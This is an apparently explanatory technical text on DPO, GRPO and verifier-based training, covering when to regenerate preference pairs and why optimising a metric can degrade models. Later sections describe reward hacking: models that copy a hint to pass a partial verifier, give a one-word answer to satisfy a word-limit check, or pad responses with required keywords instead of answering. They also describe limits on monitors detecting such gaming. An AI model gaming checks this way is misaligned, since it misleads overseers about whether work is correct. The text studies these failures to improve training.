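On AlpacaEval 2, training on fixed pairs achieved only about a quarter of online DPO's gain. GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard, but with an older judge, GPT-4-1106, online DPO scored higher, 60.1 to 55.0.

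Regenerating pairs every 100 steps made these runs unstable. With 1,000 prompts and 32 per step, each set of pairs would have been used about three times before being replaced. Responses also grew longer during training, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The researchers therefore adjusted the reward for response length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

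### Training on both signals

Many developers want a model that is good at both maths and everyday requests. Lanchantin and colleagues tried several ways of training for both with online DPO, using the verifier for maths prompts and the reward model for the rest.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
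| Maths only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Open-ended only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Open-ended, then maths | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then open-ended | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training with the reward model alone lowered the Math500 score by 12 points. It also lowered the score of a model already trained on maths, from 58.7% to 33.3%. When the maths training came second, the model kept most of its gains in maths.

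The maths stage also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.8 to 71.9, although it included no open-ended prompts. The researchers suggest this happened because both open-ended benchmarks contain some maths and code.

Mixing maths and open-ended prompts in one run lowered the Math500 score by only 1.4 points compared with training on maths alone, and the open-ended scores were higher than with open-ended training alone. Some of that improvement may come from extra data, since the mixed run had 50,000 open-ended prompts and the open-ended run had 1,000. Still, a developer who needs both skills should probably mix the prompts, or at least not end training with the reward model.

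### When responses collapse

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in some online DPO runs on maths, and the responses became extremely short. Early in training, responses were either very short or very long, and the short ones were more often correct. The chosen response therefore tended to be the shorter one, so training favoured brevity as well as correctness. The model then generated shorter responses for the next batch of pairs, which could reinforce the trend.

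Faster training made this collapse more likely. Accuracy on separate validation problems fell at the same time, so the model was not exploiting the verifier. Updating the reference model kept training stable, and responses then grew gradually longer.

In the maths runs with fresh responses, models trained with either DPO or GRPO also became much less varied in their choice of the next word. As a result, fewer prompts are likely to give a pair. A bonus for variety did not reliably prevent the loss of variety.

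The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues found useful made no difference in these runs. Chosen responses kept most of their probability without it.

### Why fixed pairs fall behind

Fixed pairs record the mistakes of the model that wrote them. If that model often drops minus signs, it may rarely do so after a few hundred training steps and mostly fail by misreading the question, but the pairs will still be about minus signs. Each pair also has less effect as its margin grows. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if a good response is missing from the pairs, nothing in the loss directly raises its probability.

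Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether fresh pairs help because of what they contain or because of when the model trains on them. They trained models of 770 million parameters with a close relative of DPO, using a larger model in place of human judges. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, but the model trained on the shuffled pairs did clearly worse than the online one on three of four tasks.

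A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the good results with pairs up to 100 steps old. Training on pairs written by the much better model from the end of an online run improved results only slightly. The models trained on fixed pairs were better at recognising which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses.

A different loss can make old data more useful. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, updated the reference model every few steps and limited how much any single token's change in probability could affect the loss. They tested this on maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that sampled new responses every 64 steps instead of every step. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule, but their version matched the every-step run at 59.3% on MATH500. However, the maths training collapsed when they updated the reference model at every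 step, and in their open-ended runs, old responses that were very improbable under the starting model gave poor results.

Studies of GRPO have reached different conclusions about how old the responses can be. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), responses up to 32 updates old did no measurable harm when training used a similar limit, known as clipping, but lowered performance by 3.5 to 6.3 points without it. *ECHO-2* (2026) reports that a lag of 11 can make standard GRPO unstable. The 100 steps that worked for DPO may therefore not work for GRPO.

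### Where regenerated pairs were not enough

Regenerated pairs have done much worse on code. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies, on a 34-billion-parameter coding model whose programs were labelled with unit tests. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten of them. It solved 15.2% of the problems before this stage of training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it solved 3.2% with regenerated pairs and 0% with fixed pairs, which also left much of its output meaningless.

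The source of the responses may explain part of this failure. The fixed pairs used programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts. On APPS, the researchers did sample five attempts from the model, but often all five failed, so they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The share of introductory problems solved within five attempts fell from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%.

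Theory also suggests why a direct reward could do better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the true reward is available but the model isn't capable of the ideal behaviour. Optimising the reward then gives the best result the model can reach, while DPO can fall short of it even with fresh pairs. Training with a reliable verifier on a task too hard for the model is close to that case.

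### What fixed pairs offer in return

Fixed pairs are easier to control because people can read a sample before training starts and remove or repair bad pairs. The verifier also doesn't have to run during training, which matters if each check takes minutes or needs specialised software.

The number of checks is also known in advance. Pang and colleagues' first round on GSM8K took roughly 225,000 checks. An RLVR run that samples 8 responses to each of 64 prompts makes 512 checks per step and passes that total after 440 steps.

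A verifier can pass many bad responses even when it checks only a few attempts per problem. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts re-examine maths solutions that a verifier had passed. On problems that needed only two attempts to produce one pass and one fail, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong, compared with 49% on problems that took five to eight attempts. Many of these wrong solutions had presumably reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

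Sampling more responses per problem brings in more of these hard cases. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rounds of DPO. The model averaged 21.7% on five maths benchmarks with two responses per problem and 20.7% with 16, even though sampling 16 produced three times as many pairs. The difference is small, but checking the extra responses didn't help.

### Drifting away from the pairs

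Training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't reward the model for finding new ways to pass the check, but it doesn't keep the model close to the responses the verifier checked.

Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and in the only training pair, A is preferred to B. The DPO loss depends on how probable A is relative to B, so a model that produces A 10% of the time, B never and C 90% of the time minimises the loss. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that training can't reach this result, because DPO never raises the probability of a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

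The objection is correct, but language models normally give every response at least a tiny probability. Even then, C would not gain if each response had its own independent score. If A, B and C start at 49%, 49% and 2%, raising A's score by 1 and lowering B's by 1 changes them to 87%, 12% and 1%. But in a neural network the same weights determine all three scores, so a change that separates A from B can also make C more probable.

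In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that this can reverse the meaning of a model's answers. They trained a small model on a single prompt, with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, and training moves it along the difference between those representations, which has little to do with the meaning the words share.

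In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a likelihood term. Pairs from a task metric may carry the same risk, because their two responses are often similar.

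This kind of drift isn't gaming, because the responses that gain probability don't do so by scoring well. It can still make a model useless. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that DPO may lose even a simple output format that GRPO keeps. A fixed set doesn't prevent overoptimisation either, since Tang and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall with both fixed and online data. A developer using fixed pairs should therefore sample new responses during training and test them, even though the results aren't used for training.

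### Choosing pairs at random

A developer who regenerates pairs could try using only the most informative ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method in online DPO, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs whose two responses the model itself scored furthest apart. It had no consistent advantage over random choice across harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

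Selecting pairs did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, it stayed within half a point of its starting accuracy. The win rate, which came from the same judge that labelled the training pairs, did not reflect such losses. With the weakest judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

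Oh and colleagues did not test maths or code. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that a different way of selecting responses greatly reduced the number of labelled pairs that DPO needed, but labelling takes almost no effort with a task metric. For checkable tasks, choosing randomly among the valid pairs is the sensible default.

### A rule for choosing

If the verifier is fast and has passed an audit, a developer should regenerate the pairs during training, starting with every 10 to 100 steps for maths and every 5 to 10 for open-ended requests. Fixed pairs are better when checks are slow or when people need to approve the data first. RLVR is worth the extra exposure to the verifier's errors if regenerated pairs stop helping, and perhaps from the start for difficult code. Before using RLVR, the developer should fuzz the verifier and set up a held-out metric.

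These intervals come from one 8-billion-parameter model writing responses of at most 2,048 tokens, and may not suit larger models or tasks that take hours. A developer can test whether new pairs help, without much compute, by training one round on fixed pairs, then comparing a second round on new pairs with the same number of extra steps on the old ones. If the new pairs don't improve the held-out metric more than the extra steps do, regenerating pairs more often is unlikely to be worthwhile.

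## Why more optimisation of a metric can make a model worse

Optimising a metric favours responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. This starts before training, because the chosen response in a preference pair is often the highest-scoring of several samples.

### Picking the best score also picks errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will score about 2.5 above average. Half of that lead is quality and half is error, so the response is really only 1.25 better than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error, with everything measured from its average:

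$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Under this rule, more selection always improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would score 4.6 above average but be only 2.3 better than average. Quality can fall only if the worst errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

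Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible responses. The score is roughly right for the common ones and far too high for the two rarest:

| Response | Share of samples | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The results of sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score follow directly from these numbers:

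| Samples | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the highest-scoring response is usually C, which is also the best. With 1,000, the samples almost always include E. The scoring rule stays the same, and the average score keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

### How far selection moves the model

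Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$, which means keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, there is a simple formula. If no two responses have the same score, a response that beats a share $u$ of all responses becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

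$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each further step costs many more samples than the last.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selecting from more samples can at most make the good output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit.

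The same is true of any pass-or-fail check. If 20% of a model's responses pass, the KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, because once a sample contains one pass, further passes are no better. Selection on a graded score can keep moving towards ever rarer responses.

### The rise and fall with reward models

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements to measure overoptimisation than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

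The small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model and method, and this $\beta$ is different from the one in the DPO loss. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. At $d = 4$ the gain would fall to zero.

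Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge answer and the large one scored much lower. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one was good again.

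Ordinary random error can't make quality fall, so the researchers attribute most of the decline to optimisation producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are less reliable for such responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may give high scores to answers that are much too long.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same distance. All of these models were from the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

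Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain in quality from $M$ comparisons within a KL divergence of $K$ is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

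where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. The logarithm grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 samples. The best gain did grow roughly as the square root of the logarithm of $M$, but for the smallest reward model the plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

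The limit applies to any method that learns from $M$ comparisons, including DPO, even if every label is correct. But the theory assumes that the quality of each response is unrelated to that of any other. Real models generalise from one response to similar ones, so they may learn more from each comparison. The limit does not apply to RLVR because it can use the verifier to score new responses indefinitely.

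### Distance does not determine the damage

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same gain, and also reached a much larger divergence before quality fell. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods.

Wahi illustrates this with a starting model that produces three responses equally often. All three are worthless, but the score wrongly rates the second as perfect. A policy that produces them 70%, 15% and 15% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting model, and the score overrates 15% of its output. Another policy, which produces them 33%, 40% and 27% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but the score overrates 40% of its output.

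KL divergence limits how much worse the overrating can become. If the score's error always lies within a range of width $M$ (here $M$ is not the number of comparisons), the average error can change by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For errors between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. At a KL divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which adds no restriction because the average of such errors can't change by more than 1 anyway.

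The same problem arises whether a developer trains a model's weights, selects among its outputs or rewrites its prompt. Wahi compares simple mathematical stand-ins for the three methods on the five responses above:

- **Weights.** Free reweighting of all the responses, which stands for training, raised average quality from 0.31 to 0.67. At the strongest setting it fell back to 0.40.
- **Selection.** Best-of-$n$ peaked at 0.68 and fell to 0.10.
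- **Prompts.** A more restricted reweighting, which stands for a change of prompt, ended at 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate on response E.

The restriction did not help when Wahi moved the largest scoring mistake to response A, which is worthless and makes up half of all samples. The restricted method then ended at 0.04.

People can read a prompt, but its effects can still be hard to foresee. Wahi reports that in a working system, an AI judge checked the reasoning behind reports of defects. A revised prompt made the reports use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

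### The same curve in DPO

Quality can still rise and then fall under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the penalty $\beta$. IPO targets a fixed margin between the two responses, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

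For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

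The usual training statistics did little to predict the decline. For a model of a given size, neither its loss nor its accuracy at telling chosen responses from rejected ones was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. Adding a length correction changed the curve, but quality still fell.

The researchers' explanation is that the preference pairs don't determine what happens to all the other responses, as Xu and colleagues' example with responses A, B and C illustrated. In a small test with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

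Even perfect data may not be enough. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) considers three equally likely responses worth 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and produces the responses in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make the first response more likely without making the second less likely.

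If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best of the three. With a penalty of $\beta = 2$, the average value falls from 2.00 to 1.88. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, but still far fewer than there are possible responses. AuxDPO, the proposed remedy, adds extra variables to the loss during training so that fitting the preferences distorts the model's probabilities less.

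### Responses that the pairs barely cover

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways thin coverage can do harm. First, a poor response that appears in only one comparison may win it by luck, and DPO then makes that response more probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true score is 1 lower than its competitor's has a 27% chance of winning. Second, a good response may lose its only comparison, and training then makes it less probable, even if the starting model produced it often. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed cases with three responses in which DPO and several related methods fail in each of these ways with a probability of at least 10%, and staying close to the reference model does not prevent these failures.

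The results of an exact check don't depend on chance, but if the check gives the wrong result for a rare kind of response, the training data may contain no other pair to correct the mistake.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about responses on which there is little data. Its advantage appears in a measure of how well the data cover a policy. For a single prompt, this is

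$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is the share of the data that consists of response $y$. A policy that always gives a response making up 10% of the data has a $C$ of 10. If the response makes up a millionth of the data, $C$ is a million. The guarantees for DPO depend on the largest $C$ of any possible policy, so one badly covered response can ruin them. Those for pessimistic methods depend only on the $C$ of the good policy that the developer hopes to match.

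*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used one part of these methods, the likelihood term for chosen responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χPO, which changes the penalty in DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER-DL. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which uses several models.

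| Method | How it differs from DPO | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a likelihood term | Also rewards the model for making chosen responses more probable | The data cover the responses of a known policy well |
| χPO | Penalises large increases in a response's probability much more heavily | The responses came from the reference model |
| POWER-DL | Replaces the KL penalty with a form of weighted entropy, and reduces the effect of doubtful labels | The data cover a good policy well |
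| PEPO | Trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all of them find probable | The prompts and responses form a finite list, each with its own adjustable probability |

POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K maths problems, its effect ranged from a 0.6-point loss to a 7.1-point gain, while DPO and SimPO, a related method, sometimes lost as much as 13.7 points.

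Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses came from many models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped. PEPO's win rate rose and stayed up when it used enough models. At their best, the PEPO version of Llama won 76.1% of comparisons and the χPO version won 70.7%. But PEPO produces several trained models, and the developer has to run all of them to generate each response.

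UltraFeedback violates χPO's assumption, while pairs sampled from the model in training come much closer to meeting it. But none of these methods corrects the metric. If the verifier passes the same kind of bad response thousands of times, the data cover that kind of response very well, so a method's pessimism does not discourage it.

### What full optimisation of a pass-or-fail check does

For a pass-or-fail check, it is possible to work out exactly where ideal training would end. Under the objective introduced in the background section, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, every passing response gets the same factor, $w = e^{1/\beta}$, and every failing response gets a factor of 1. A model that passed a share $P$ of the time before training will then pass a share

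$$P' = \frac{Pw}{Pw + 1 - P}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, $w$ grows and $P'$ approaches 100%. But because all passing responses get the same factor, their proportions don't change. If the passing responses included ten right answers for every gamed one before training, they will have the same ratio afterwards.

The table shows the result of full optimisation in three cases. In the last case, the check might require a layout that most good answers lack.

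| Responses before training | Good answers before | Good answers after | Gamed or empty answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% right, 2% gamed, the rest wrong and failing | 20% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.1% right, 2% gamed, the rest wrong and failing | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% good and passing, 5% empty but passing, 85% good but failing | 95% | 67% | 33% |

The verifier has the same fault in the first two cases, which differ only in the difficulty of the task. On the hard task, right answers become almost 50 times as common, but a developer who trusts a pass rate near 100% would be wrong about 19 responses in 20. A wrong answer that looks right may also be worse for a user than an obvious failure.

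Good answers become rarer only in the last case, where passing responses are worse on average than failing ones. For a single prompt, this comparison determines whether optimisation raises or lowers quality. More optimisation moves quality steadily towards the average of the passing responses, so quality doesn't change direction along the way.

The share of good answers can still rise and then fall when prompts differ. Suppose that on half of the prompts, half of the model's answers are good and pass, and the rest are bad and fail. On the other half of the prompts, 99.9% of answers are good but fail, and the remaining 0.1% are empty but pass. Before training, 75% of all answers are good. With $\beta = 0.3$, 97% are good, because the first half of the prompts has improved and the second has hardly changed. With $\beta = 0.1$, only 52% are good, because most answers to the second half are now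 empty.

### What the calculation leaves out

The result applies to a policy that can set the probability of each response separately. In practice, one network handles all prompts, so it can learn a trick that works on every prompt, such as writing "python", faster than it learns to solve the problems.

Real training also uses small samples. In the hard case above, about 15% of groups of eight responses would contain a gamed response, and under 1% would contain a correct one. Training may therefore teach the model to game the metric before the model has produced many correct answers.

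If the developer replaces the reference model with the newly trained one after each round, the factors multiply, so ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ have the same ideal result as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty in each round therefore doesn't limit the total movement. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed repeated rounds of GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed reference model. The pass rate converges to a level that depends on the starting pass rate and the penalty, and is always higher than the starting rate.

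The proportions sometimes stay about the same in real training. In Zhang's runs with weak Python tests, training mostly selected errors the model was already making, and the share of rewarded programs with those errors barely changed.

### When the reward rises and correctness falls

In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published an analysis of how the proportions change during training. It assumes that the verifier passes every correct response, so the only errors are false positives. If $p$ is the pass rate and $q$ is the gamed share of the passes, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. Over a small step of training, correctness falls while the reward rises if

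$$p\,\Delta q > (1-q)\,\Delta p, \qquad \Delta p > 0$$

The left side is the loss in correct responses as gamed ones replace them, and the right side is the gain from the higher pass rate. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the gamed share of passing responses rises from 30% to 50%, correct responses fall from 35% to 30% of all responses.

Whether the gamed share grows depends on two effects. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a change to the model's weights most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, gamed and failing responses. The gamed share grows when

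$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over failing ones also favour gamed responses over correct ones. The second term is never negative. It grows with $q$ because gamed responses contribute more to each update as they become more common, so their growth can be self-reinforcing.

In the simplest setting, the model chooses between one correct, one gamed and one failing response, each with its own adjustable score. The condition then reduces to $q > 0.5$, so the more common of the two passing responses becomes even more common relative to the other. The gamed share would shrink in the first case in the table above and grow in the second.

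When responses share features, the gamed share can grow from a lower starting point. Moya and colleagues trained a small simulated model with initial gamed shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. Correctness rose throughout the 10% run, rose and then fell in the 30% run, and fell throughout the 50% run.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. Correct and copied responses both passed, so if training had kept them in equal proportion, about half of the final responses would have been correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed but only 2.2% were correct.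 Copying the hint passed the check on every prompt, while a correct response required working through the rules each time.

The record of such a run doesn't show whether a passing response is really correct, because that has no effect on the rewards, the updates or the responses sampled later. Two tasks with the same verifier but different right answers would therefore produce the same record. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can reliably detect gaming, and that no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer gamed responses without also risking correct ones. The same limit applies to a KL penalty. Someone who reads the responses and knows the task can do better, because they add information that the verifier doesn't have.

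They supplied such information by auditing passing responses to see whether they were actually correct. Their correction makes the gamed responses found in the audit less probable, but removes any part of that change that would slow the rise in the pass rate. In the final model, 97.2% of responses were correct when every passing response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The audits were always right, because the researchers had designed the task and could compute every correct answer.

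## When the check covers only part of the task

A check can give the right verdict every time and still mislead training, because it measures only part of what the developer wants. This differs from the weak test suites discussed earlier, which pass programs that don't work. Suppose a user asks a model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. A program can count the words perfectly, and the one-word response "config" passes. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on such checks gave that response.

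### Constraints the models had not practised

Developers often use IFEval to test how well a model obeys format constraints. The benchmark has 25 constraint templates, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same models could obey constraints they had not seen.

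The IFBench benchmark has 300 prompts, made by adding 58 new constraints to real users' requests. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires words at a set interval to be in another language, such as every fifth word in French. A person checked that each constraint made sense for its request. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

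The models had therefore learned the 25 templates better than the general skill. This is closer to overfitting than to overoptimisation, because new constraints of the same kind are enough to reveal it. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints for training, separate from the 58 in the test, and found that training on a wider variety improved results on unseen constraints. Putting up to five or six constraints in one training prompt also helped, although IFBench prompts contain at most two.

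Even the numbers used in a training constraint affect how well a model follows it. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the lower range. Training on a wide range that included the test values worked about as well as training on those values alone, and often better.

### Preference pairs from constraint checks

Pyatkin and colleagues built preference pairs by writing prompts with up to five constraints and collecting responses from five models. The chosen response had to satisfy every constraint, and the rejected response had to break at least one.

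The share of responses that satisfied every constraint, and so qualified as chosen, ranged from 6% for Llama3-8B to 26% for Qwen-72B. If the five models had succeeded independently, taking one response from each would have produced a chosen response for about 58% of prompts. But the models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts, so using several helped less than that. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five.

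This left 31,751 prompts with a pair. The researchers compared DPO with GRPO, using these prompts and the same verifiers for both. They started from two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, one trained only to imitate good responses and one that had also had general DPO training.

| Starting model | Training on constraints | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | DPO | 76.89% | 25.2% |
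| Imitation only | GRPO | 85.77% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then general DPO | DPO | 79.67% | 29.3% |
| Imitation, then general DPO | GRPO | 89.65% | 30.6% |

GRPO won every comparison, but by very different amounts. Starting from the model with general DPO training, it led by 10 points on IFEval and by 1.3 points on IFBench, which is about four prompts out of 300. The training prompts included IFEval's own templates, so GRPO's advantage was mostly on constraints the model had been trained on.

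The pairs were also fixed and came from other models, so DPO with regenerated pairs might have done better. The comparison covers only constraint scores, so it doesn't show which method harmed the content of the answers more. The pairing rule didn't require the chosen response to be a good answer.

### Obedient responses that don't answer

The best GRPO recipe tested raised the DPO-trained Tulu model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its maths and general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points.

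One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over. All passing responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so solving the pricing problem as well would not have increased the reward.

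Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the request alone, with the constraints removed from the prompt. It rated responses from before the constraint training higher than those from after it.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. If a user wants a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, the best summary will almost certainly break the rule. A good response has to compromise between following the rule and summarising well, and a constraint check measures only whether the response follows the rule.

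Training on format checks can also damage skills unrelated to format. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a reasoning model whose IFEval score rose from 77.1% to 84.1% after reinforcement learning on constraints alone, while its score on the AIME25 maths problems fell from 73.2% to 65.2%.

They fixed this by going back to the model from before the constraint training. They trained it to match the constraint-trained model's token probabilities on prompts with constraints, and its own original probabilities on all other prompts. The resulting model scored 83.7% on IFEval and 73.4% on AIME25. This method protects other skills, but it is unlikely to prevent empty answers to constrained requests, because the teacher for those requests is the model that learned from the checks.

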